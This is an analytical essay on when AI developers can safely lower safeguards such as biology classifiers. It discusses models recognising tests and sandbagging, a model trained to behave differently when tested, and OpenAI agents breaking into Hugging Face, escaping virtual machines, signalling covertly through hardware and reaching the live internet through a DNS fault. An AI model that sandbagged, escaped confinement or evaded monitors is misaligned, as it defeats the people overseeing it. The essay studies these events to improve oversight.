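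The gap can be very wide, as *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) shows for a different ability, recognising tests. Researchers from LASR Labs, a research programme, and the UK government's AI Security Institute showed models records of past conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On records from two benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified at most 5 per cent as tests when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but more than 89 per cent of the same records when asked where the conversation came from. Both benchmarks consist of realistic work, so the model may have read the first question as one about the task. Even so, a tester who had asked only the first question would have concluded that GPT-5.4 could not recognise these tests.

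An earlier study had chosen five questions that worked well on one model and used them on all the others. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set like this can understate a model's ability by up to 0.08, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1, so they searched for the best questions for each model separately. A developer that reuses last year's prompts on this year's model could similarly understate its ability in biology.

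Users also connect models to search engines, databases and specialised software after release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents, which carry out work in many steps, may have capabilities in combination with biological tools that testers do not see when they evaluate either one alone. A clean result for the model alone therefore does not cover the combination.

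Repeating the same test adds little evidence that a safeguard is no longer needed. Suppose staff put the chance that the biology model is dangerous at 40 per cent, and their test clears a dangerous model 1 time in 10 by bad luck and always clears a harmless one. After one clean result, the chance of danger falls to about 6 per cent. But suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance that their method cannot draw out the dangerous ability at all. One clean result then lowers the chance of danger only to about 20 per cent, and ten clean results lower it only to about 17 per cent, because every run shares the same flaw. Two clean results from methods with unrelated flaws would lower it to about 8 per cent, which is below the 10 per cent above which the classifier was worth running in the decision model. Adding a second method therefore lowers the chance of danger more than repeating the first method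 nine times.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that sandbags on purpose has to tell tests from real use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic also reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such awareness rose from 20 to 80 per cent over its training.

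These figures would miss any case in which a model recognised a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues therefore had 12 models rate how test-like 746 records were, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. The scores ran from 0.76, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI families, the newest model scored highest.

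This measures what models can do when asked to look for signs of a test. It does not show that they look for such signs unasked, or that they then behave differently, which Li and colleagues describe as an open problem. The method also relies on the models answering honestly, and a model that was hiding its abilities could also hide its ability to recognize tests.

Two other findings, both described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), are somewhat reassuring. Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models say they are in a test, saying so has little effect on their behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently, so a high awareness score is not evidence of sandbagging.

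Some evaluators still think tests are unreliable when the model is aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developer intends, because the model so often said it was being tested. But an alignment test is easier to spoil than a capability test. A model that recognises an alignment test need only behave well for a while to pass it. To fail a biology test deliberately, it would have to get enough dangerous questions wrong while still doing well on the ordinary biology that draws on the same knowledge. Testers can look for that pattern, although a model will also show it without deliberately failing if its developer removed pathogen research from the training data.

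Developers can also examine a model's internals. All six open-weight models in the same study internally represented the difference between tests and real use, at least in some layers. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. An outside auditor who can only send a model questions cannot use these methods. Anthropic, which has access to its own models' internals, judged in February 2026 that the deceptive abilities of Opus 4.6 were not great enough to invalidate its evidence.

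Testers must rule out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, on biology tests, though it is much less well documented than poor elicitation. Both errors make a model look less dangerous than it is, which favours lowering the safeguard. Models rarely appear to have a dangerous ability that they lack, but this can happen if a model cheats on a test or has seen the answers in training. Evidence of either matters a great deal to anyone who wants a safeguard lowered.

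### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections for Opus 4, it warned that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. Nine months later, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick, easy biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them is not a strong argument that the risk is high. Karnofsky wrote the same month that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of high risk, despite a well-resourced randomised trial.

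The quick tests are useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities in weak models. Once every new model scores well on them, they no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and rerunning them cannot justify moving a model back to a lower level of safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report gives results from slower tests alongside the performance level the company associates with ASL-3.

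| Test | Model under ASL-3 | Model under ASL-2 | ASL-3 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to internet only | 2.53 times (Opus 4) | 1.70 times (Sonnet 4) | 2.8 times |
| First long virology task | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) | 0.76 (Haiku 4.5) | 0.8 |
| Second long virology task | 0.912 (Opus 4.6) | 0.635 (Sonnet 4) | 0.8 |

In the planning trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25 per cent and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent, and every participant made at least one error that Deloitte considered critical.

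On this test, Opus 4 fell short of the ASL-3 level, which was 2.8 times the internet score, or 70 per cent. If Anthropic had written "below 2.8 times" as its reversal condition, the model would have met it on the day the protections took effect. But the Opus 4 result had a margin of 13 points either way, so it could have been as high as 76 per cent. The Sonnet 4 result was 42 per cent with a margin of 11 points, so it was well short even at the top of its range. A sound reversal condition would require the top of the range, rather than the average, to fall below the level.

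Anthropic gives three reasons why better scores have not settled the matter. Its staff are unsure how skilled a real attacker would be. Experts disagree about how much depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill of turning theory into working experiments. Testers also have to use stand-in tasks, because they cannot ask anyone to carry out the dangerous ones.

Anthropic's way of choosing tests also slows the collection of new evidence. Since Opus 4, it has applied ASL-3 to every model it judges, from automated tests, to have similar or greater general capability. It reserves the costly planning trials for models below the frontier, which may or may not need ASL-3. This is a reasonable use of money, but it means the company runs its most informative biology test on models that might stay under the weaker protections, not on models under ASL-3 that might be moved back to them.

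### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on novices comes from a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered the design in advance, and the scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

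The main outcome was success in all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) succeeded, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
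| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, gives the individual rates in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* Among all participants, no difference on a single task was statistically significant, though the difference for growing cells came close. The AI group mastered cell growth about six days sooner, and more of its members reached each intermediate step for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

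Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimate that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both AI lowering a novice's chances and AI more than doubling them.

The trial was too small for its main question. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they observed, they calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. A developer that lowered its safeguards whenever such a trial found no significant difference would therefore have about a 64 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a model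 that doubled the odds. That is far above any error rate at which a reversible trigger came out better in the decision model.

But the trial is evidence against large effects. Experts and practised forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it, a bigger gain than the trial found. Models that beat specialists on written virology questions gave novices modest help at most. Participants struggled to get good answers, particularly on assembling DNA, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. So high benchmark scores, the basis for much of the alarm about biology, can overstate how much a model helps a beginner.

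This is probably the trial that Anthropic and Karnofsky had in mind, though neither named it. Anthropic wrote of supporting "an extensive wet-lab trial" with ambiguous results, and Hong and colleagues describe theirs as the largest and longest of its kind. The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, helped fund it, and the researchers thank four Anthropic employees for help with design and operations. The dates fit less well, because on 24 February 2026, six days after the date on the paper, Karnofsky described the results as forthcoming.

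### What the result says about newer and older models

The trial began to go out of date while it was running. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so they had the newer models only for the final weeks. By the time the paper appeared, Anthropic was selling Opus 4.6. Anthropic says a main reason such studies leave it uncertain is that more powerful models are on sale by the time they finish.

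Newer models may also make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. On four sets of laboratory questions, including ones on handling DNA sequences and planning how to assemble them, Opus 4.6 beats the human baseline on all four, while Sonnet 4 fell short on all of them. Better benchmark scores may not lead to better laboratory work, as the trial showed, but a developer cannot assume that newer models still make the mistakes that limited the older ones. Users' skill with AI can also change. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk.

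The result is more relevant to Opus 4. Participants could use the model from the first day, without the classifier whose removal is in question, and they were similar to the people Anthropic's threshold describes. They also had every other leading model of the time, so the trial measured the models' combined effect. If the models together gave little help, Opus 4 alone is unlikely to have given much more.

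It would still be a mistake to remove the classifier on this evidence. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, so the bench trial did not test the job of obtaining them. The planning trial found that Opus 4 raised scores on that step by a factor of two and a half, and the bench trial cannot overturn that result. Comparing the 2.62 at the top of the bench trial's interval with Anthropic's 2.8 also does not show that the model passed, because the first figure compares success rates at the bench and the second compares grades for written plans.

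The result supports Anthropic's decision not to apply ASL-3 to Sonnet 4. Anthropic considered the model too weak to need it, and the trial gives no sign that this was wrong.

### Evidence that could justify a stand-down

The most persuasive evidence would show that the original concern was based on a mistake. If the biology model scored highly because the questions had leaked into its training data, the developer only has to show that there was never good evidence of a dangerous ability, not that the ability is absent. This would take a lot of work for Opus 4, because the benchmarks, the planning trial and the outside experts all supported the same concern, and the developer would have to explain each one separately.

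A trial could also show that a safeguard is no longer needed, if the developer designed it to rule out a stated amount of help. The developer would have to decide beforehand how much help is tolerable, then require the whole interval to fall below that figure. Neither Anthropic's threshold nor OpenAI's gives such a number. Participants would need the model without its safeguards, thorough training in how to use it, and whatever tools an attacker could add. They would have to attempt each step that caused the original concern, including the planning. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed using the internet alone, a standard calculation gives roughly 350 people in each group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Scoring intermediate steps would reduce the number but give a less direct answer.

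The evidence also has to match the safeguard. Anthropic removed some training data from its models to limit dangerous abilities, and says that a sophisticated thief with the weights could plausibly undo this with further training. A test of the model as customers use it might therefore justify removing the classifier, but not relaxing the security of the weights. Testers would have to retrain the model as a thief might and test it again before relaxing that security.

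Several reassuring results should not count as evidence that a safeguard is no longer needed. A low score from a single method could mean either that the model is weak or that the elicitation was poor. A small trial that finds no significant difference may have missed one. If a model does not mention that it is being tested, that is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed, since models that do not reason aloud mention it less than 1 per cent of the time even though many of them can recognise a test. A clean result for last year's model does not transfer to this year's.

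Whoever makes the case for removing a safeguard should not be the only one to judge it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, which saw some non-public material, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion, and raised significant issues with the report's analytical rigour. Automated research poses a different danger from biological weapons, but removing a safeguard would rest on the same kind of argument, in which a company explains why its own model is safe enough.

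A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues takes most of a year from first session to published result, so a developer can rarely finish one before it releases a newer model. The results will usually come in time only for older models that customers still use.

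## What companies did when they were free to loosen

Supporters of a ratchet expect commercial pressure to wear safeguards down and a ban on loosening to prevent this. Developers' actions in 2025 and 2026 give some evidence on both points. OpenAI and Anthropic each rewrote its safety framework, and OpenAI halted parts of its training and later restarted them, all without needing an outside body's permission. The evidence covers two companies over about eighteen months, and most of it comes from their own announcements.

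### Two revisions in the spring of 2025

OpenAI replaced its December 2023 *Preparedness Framework* with a new version in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, compares the two. In the old version, OpenAI promised that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit its test results, either by reproducing them or by reviewing the method. Under the new one, outsiders take part only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. OpenAI also dropped its promise to test versions of its models further trained for a particular kind of misuse, which can reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss. According to the commentary, OpenAI had kept neither promise, and the new rule on outside review is weaker than the old one but more honest.

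Other changes made the framework stronger. The old version had one sentence on the danger that a model might act against its developer's intentions, while the new one covers that danger even when OpenAI is using a model only internally. The old version also measured risk partly by testing a model for dangerous abilities with its protections switched on. A model could pass such a test by refusing a plain question, even if a jailbreak would get the answer. The new version treats resistance to jailbreaks as one way to show that the protections work. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger, a change the commentary endorses, and added its escape clause for competitors.

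A rule against loosening would have been awkward to apply here. If it had covered the text as a whole, OpenAI would have had to keep a flawed test. If it had covered each promise separately, OpenAI could not have deleted its promise of audits, but the rule would not have made the company act on that promise.

Anthropic made a much smaller amendment on 14 May 2025, which excluded more insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. About a week later, it announced that Opus 4 would run under that standard.

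Critics saw Anthropic as weakening its standard just before it had to meet it. Anthropic called the change a minor revision. Karnofsky's account of staff disagreeing about what the standard required gives that reading some support, because ambiguous wording does need clarifying. But Anthropic chose the easier interpretation days before it had to meet the standard, when it had an obvious reason to do so.

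Another dispute that month concerned Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, it had published the capability thresholds that would call for ASL-4, but not the detailed warning-sign tests that the 2023 policy also promised. A company spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated because a revision in October 2024 had changed how safety levels worked. An employee added that the thresholds were clear and that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against them. However, the company's public list of changes between versions did not mention that it had dropped the promise. Readers could learn this only from a linked document that marked up the old text.

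### The end of Anthropic's commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It argued that if it paused to build protections while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

The argument depends on how others would respond to a pause. Karnofsky expects that some companies close behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity. He thinks a company that stopped alone to raise the alarm would look deluded in the current political climate, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. GovAI sees more value in a pause. It says a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted governments or rivals to act on the problem Anthropic says it cannot solve alone. Nobody has tested either prediction with a long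 pause.

The revision removed some promises, kept others and added new ones.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Promised for more capable future models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Models that could automate AI research | A written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Recommended for the whole industry, at a higher threshold |
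| ASL-3 protections | Promised | Promised |
| Reports on the company's overall risk | No promise | Every three to six months, including some models used only internally |
| A competitor with more effective protections | No promise | Significant effort to match them, if the cost is comparable |

GovAI's first reaction was rather negative, mainly because dropping the pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. It became more positive on a closer reading, partly because Anthropic was weakening only its promises about stronger measures later, not any measure already in force.

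GovAI preferred the new policy, which openly abandoned the commitment, to two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which in the company's view would have meant falling behind. It could also have kept the commitment and invoked the escape clause when the time came, but that would have rewarded staff for arguing that a release added little to the risk, whether or not this was true.

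GovAI still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its published reports, with independent review only in narrow circumstances. It argued that Anthropic could have bound itself in other ways without giving up much, for example by promising a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve releases above a certain level of capability. It also found it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet its remaining unconditional promises.

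### People who had taken the promise as binding

Oliver Habryka, a prominent figure in the AI safety community, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's scaling policy bound it to the mast. He had been asking about what he took to be an earlier promise not to push AI capabilities forward. Many of the employees denied that Anthropic had broken any such promise, but said the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it. By his account, their only caveat was that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned more, and none said it depended on other companies adopting something similar. He makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments he found clear and consistent.

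Habryka argues that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. He thinks Anthropic should have presented the policy as an internal document published for transparency.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had publicly defended the policy, replies that the text did make clear when the company would pause. He had not claimed that Anthropic would never change those conditions. He now thinks people should expect less from such policies, because their value depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he considers extremely unlikely.

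Other critics had expected Anthropic to adjust its protections as it learned, but to keep the link between a dangerous ability and a pause. Some say that people chose jobs because of it. Karnofsky answers that he would never have agreed that only the details would change, since the first version of a new kind of policy is usually poor. He wishes the original had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment, but he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans because of it.

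Habryka's evidence consists of private conversations, which outsiders cannot check, though it fits GovAI's account of how people understood the commitment.

### What reputation can enforce

Anthropic's board can amend the policy, so a ratchet in it would have been no harder to remove than the pause commitment. Only what the company would lose by going back on its word deters it from dropping such a rule. Critics made this point when Karnofsky cited hostile reactions as a drawback of rigid commitments, arguing that the prospect of public anger had given the commitments their force.

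A company will keep an inconvenient promise only as long as breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. The ASL-3 classifiers have become cheap to run, so the embarrassment of removing them would probably outweigh the savings. A pause that might last years could make a company lose its place among the leading developers, which would be much worse than embarrassment. Anthropic kept the classifiers and dropped the pause, as this reasoning would predict.

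On this account, a strict ratchet is hard to sustain because the burden of obeying it builds up for as long as it lasts, while repealing it embarrasses the company only once, and perhaps less if other companies do the same. GovAI worries that other developers will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

A ratchet on safeguards in use would not have blocked any of these three revisions either. OpenAI deleted a promise of audits that its critic said it was not carrying out. Anthropic narrowed a standard before announcing that it met the standard, and later withdrew promises about protections it had not yet built. In the public record, companies under pressure seem to have weakened their promises before their protections. The clearest loosening of a safeguard in use came in August 2026, when Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier, which it had launched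 as a broad stopgap.

There are two plausible reasons for this pattern. First, a company loses nothing by withdrawing a promise about a model that doesn't exist yet, but if it removes a running classifier, it has to explain the decision to colleagues, and perhaps to the public. Second, outsiders can see changes to a published text much more easily than changes to a classifier's sensitivity. If the second reason explains most of the pattern, the record understates how much protections have weakened.

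### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

Companies also tightened their safeguards in 2026, in ways that slowed their work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if the models could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

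OpenAI announced its two-week halt to reinforcement learning on 18 August, in a post that referred to the halt as already over, so it had published no restart conditions beforehand. It used the time to harden its research environments, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. OpenAI itself decided that these measures were enough, and its post mentions no outside check.

Separately, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. As its framework required, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically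 because of cyber risk.

This pause had something close to a written reversal condition. Each piece of work could resume once OpenAI had moved it to an environment that met the new requirements, which the company outlined on 18 August. The environment had to isolate model-written code and prevent any single compromised service from opening a route to the internet on its own. Work on safety and alignment moved first. OpenAI wrote the requirements and judged whether each piece of work met them.

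In its post, OpenAI set only general conditions for its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Smaller runs had to produce more evidence of alignment and validate the safeguards, but OpenAI named no score, deadline or reviewer. The run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the post, and OpenAI reported the restart on 1 September.

OpenAI's stated reason was that new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not report what the smaller runs had shown, although the August post had made their results part of the condition. The September post gives some evidence about alignment. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. But the large runs OpenAI had held back were for later versions of Astra, and OpenAI did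 not say that it had based the restart on these tests. The post mentions outside testers for the protections on Astra's release but none for the restart.

### The September halt

Twenty-three days after that restart, an OpenAI model found a fault in the system that translates web addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot during a search task. OpenAI had removed live internet access from its frontier training and given the models a stored copy of the web instead. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI has not linked the incident to the run it restarted in August, but the incident casts doubt on the company's judgement that its training environments were secure.

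Reports give different dates for the start of the pause. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September. OpenAI's statement of 23 October, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, gives 20 September. So does Infobae's *OpenAI frenó el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), which dates the company's first report on the incident to 25 September. OpenAI also counts 11 days from the start of the pause to the restart on 1 October, which fits only 20 September.

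OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. This time it published its conditions before restarting. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that it had closed the gap and carried out additional red-teaming. OpenAI also ruled out resuming training of the model involved.

This pause had the clearest terms for ending of the group, but they were weak. Confirming that one gap is closed gives little information about other gaps. The requirement for more red-teaming did not specify a result, so OpenAI could have met it whatever the testers found.

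OpenAI had teams of agents, running on its models most capable of cyberattack, try to break out of its research environments. The agents discovered previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape from the virtual machines that confine them, and ways for isolated agents to communicate through the computer's hardware. OpenAI had kept a few connections open for purposes such as logging and authentication. In almost every one of these services, the agents found weaknesses that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

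OpenAI repaired what the agents found and restarted on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's assessment that there was no known route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our ...". That standard is lower than having no route at all, though it may be sensible, since no network is perfectly sealed and OpenAI also relies on its monitors. But OpenAI had not stated the standard in September, when readers could have judged whether it was strict enough.

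The public learned of the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Until then, anyone relying on OpenAI's September report would have had reason to think the pause was still in force. OpenAI judged that it had met the conditions, and its published statements describe no outside check of the restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, in a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, had found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system but had not verified the company's fixes.

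### How the pauses ended

Anthropic's position also changed over these months. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The company has since postponed early training of its next model. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* adds that Anthropic has begun restricting internet access for its newest models.

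| Pause | Restart conditions published beforehand | Who judges them | Outside check of the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two-week halt to reinforcement learning | None | OpenAI | None mentioned |
| OpenAI, Astra work below the stricter security standard | Security requirements, in outline | OpenAI | None mentioned |
| OpenAI, largest planned run, held until 28 August | General aims, with no measure | OpenAI | None mentioned |
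| OpenAI, most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | Gap closed and more red-teaming | OpenAI | None mentioned |
| Anthropic, early training postponed to January | A date, then the company's own assessment | Anthropic | Not yet due |

When OpenAI slowed work on Astra, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* cited Anthropic's reversal in February and expressed doubt that the pause would survive commercial pressure. OpenAI's two completed halts, both across its most advanced models, lasted two weeks and 11 days. Their short length is weak evidence that pressure ended them early, because a company that finds and repairs a specific fault also has a good reason to resume. An outsider could not tell which explanation is right without knowing what standard OpenAI had set before it knew the results, and OpenAI published nothing that precise.

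OpenAI's pauses only partly contradict Karnofsky's claim that companies were not planning to stop alone, whatever their policies implied. OpenAI did stop on its own, and for Astra it acted under its own framework. But it stopped for weeks, after its agents had broken into another company or escaped OpenAI's controls, or after its tests could not rule out the Critical level. Karnofsky was writing about pauses that could last years, before any comparable harm. OpenAI's conduct suggests that developers will accept short pauses with a foreseeable end, but it gives little reason to expect them to accept long ones.

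A ratchet could sensibly have applied to the protections that replaced the pauses, but not to the pauses, because a pause that can never end would stop the company's research. By the end of the summer, OpenAI had stronger isolation, wider monitoring and offline training. In practice its safeguards only tightened, but the company has not promised to keep them.

OpenAI's rule on offline training is the clearest case. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported it as a new restriction, though the run that escaped in September should already have been offline. According to Business Standard, OpenAI intends to block internet access until it believes its safeguards are adequate. The rule is a reversible trigger without a reversal condition, because OpenAI has published no test of adequacy and named nobody else to apply one. OpenAI also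 says that training and most testing do not need the live internet, so it would give up little at present by promising to keep the rule until an outside body agreed to lift it.

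## Rules that are easy to trigger and hard to undo

OpenAI could make its rule on offline training firmer without making it permanent. Developers have several ways to make a safeguard easy to raise and slow to lower. Companies already use some of these, and others come from research on AI agents. A developer may still drop a safeguard too soon, or the terms for lowering it may be so hard to meet that the rule works as a ratchet.

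### Different standards for on and off

A developer can require less evidence to switch a safeguard on than to switch it off. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It recommends thresholds with a safety margin, because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. That margin makes a safeguard start early. A separate margin for switching it off keeps the developer from removing it because of a chance result.

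Suppose the developer gives the biology model a monthly test, scored out of 100, and treats 50 as the danger line. The table shows ten invented results under three rules. The model does not change in the first seven months, but in month 6 the testers use a poor set of prompts. Before month 8, the developer retrains the model without data on pathogens, which lowers its actual ability.

| Month | Score | On at 50 or more, off below 50 | On at 50 or more, off below 40 | On at 50 or more, off after three results in a row below 40 |
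|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | 52 | On | On | On |
| 3 | 49 | Off | On | On |
| 4 | 51 | On | On | On |
| 5 | 48 | Off | On | On |
| 6 | 39 | Off | Off | On |
| 7 | 52 | On | On | On |
| 8 | 38 | Off | Off | On |
| 9 | 36 | Off | Off | On |
| 10 | 37 | Off | Off | Off |

With a single threshold of 50, the developer switches the classifier on or off six times, and an attacker who is refused in month 4 only has to try again in month 5. Lowering the switch-off threshold to 40 prevents the switching caused by small random changes, but the low result caused by poor prompts in month 6 still turns the classifier off. Requiring three low results in a row prevents that too, but keeps the classifier running for two months after the retraining.

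Repeating the test would not reveal a flaw shared by all three results, so the model would have been cleared if the prompts had been poor every month.

The gap can also keep the classifier on for a harmless model. Suppose a model's true score is 45 and chance typically moves each result by about 3 points. Over a year of monthly tests, at least one result has about a 44 per cent chance of reaching 50 and switching the classifier on. The chance that any given three results in a row then fall below 40 is about 1 in 9,000, so the classifier will in practice stay on. The developer can avoid this by basing the decision to switch it off on a more accurate test, such as a trial with novices, instead of a lower score on the same test.

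In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) used simulation to test a rule that lowers an AI agent's authority more readily than it raises it. The rule sets authority using a score that combines trust, stability and risk. If the score drops by more than 0.10 in one step, the rule cuts the agent's authority immediately. It raises authority by one level only after three consecutive scores at least 0.05 above the top of the current level.

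In 100 simulated runs where conditions suddenly got worse, the uneven rule cut authority at once. The even rule, which needed three readings in both directions, took two steps longer. But when the same decline took between 5 and 20 steps, the uneven rule cut authority in only 4 runs, because in the others no single drop was large enough. On average, agents under the uneven rule held too much authority for 16 to 19 of the 20 steps in the decline, compared with about 10 under the even rule.

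A safeguard trigger should respond to how capable a model is, not only to how much it has changed since the last update. Ten updates that each add 3 points would raise a model's score by 30 points without setting off a trigger that requires a 10-point jump between updates. Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided this problem by comparing a new model with the last one that went through full testing, so small gains added up.

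### Minimum periods and review dates

A minimum period requires the developer to keep a safeguard for a fixed time after activation, such as six months, regardless of early evidence. This prevents the developer from dropping the safeguard over early complaints, made before customers are used to the classifier and staff have refined it. It also makes activation slightly harder to justify. In the earlier decision model, where the trial takes four months, a six-month minimum raises the probability of danger at which it is worth acting from 10 to about 14 per cent. Staff may also come to treat the end of the period as the date for removing the safeguard.

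A fixed review date avoids that if the safeguard continues unless someone makes a successful case against it. Preparing a case takes work, so if a safeguard lapses by default, a busy or reluctant company can lose it by doing nothing. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly put the burden on those who want to continue training, arguing that a developer should need structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Anthropic's postponed training has the opposite default.

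Reviews can become a formality, particularly when the people who want a safeguard removed do not attend. AI can also change a lot in a year. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of whether developers should release model weights, proposes that a release decision should state what would reopen it. Events that would prompt a review before the next generation of models include new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, the removal of guardrails and a failure to deploy promised protections. A developer could use events like these alongside a yearly review date.

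A review should also check that the safeguard is running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic's biological classifiers had been inactive for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. Rules about who may approve a stand-down give no protection when a safeguard stops working without anyone deciding to lower it.

### An independent signature and advance notice

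The designs described so far let the developer judge its own evidence. Another option is to let the developer raise a safeguard on its own but require someone without a commercial stake to approve lowering it. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes this division for AI agents. Anyone can reduce an agent's autonomy without permission, but a human must authorise each increase, and the agent never sets its own level of autonomy.

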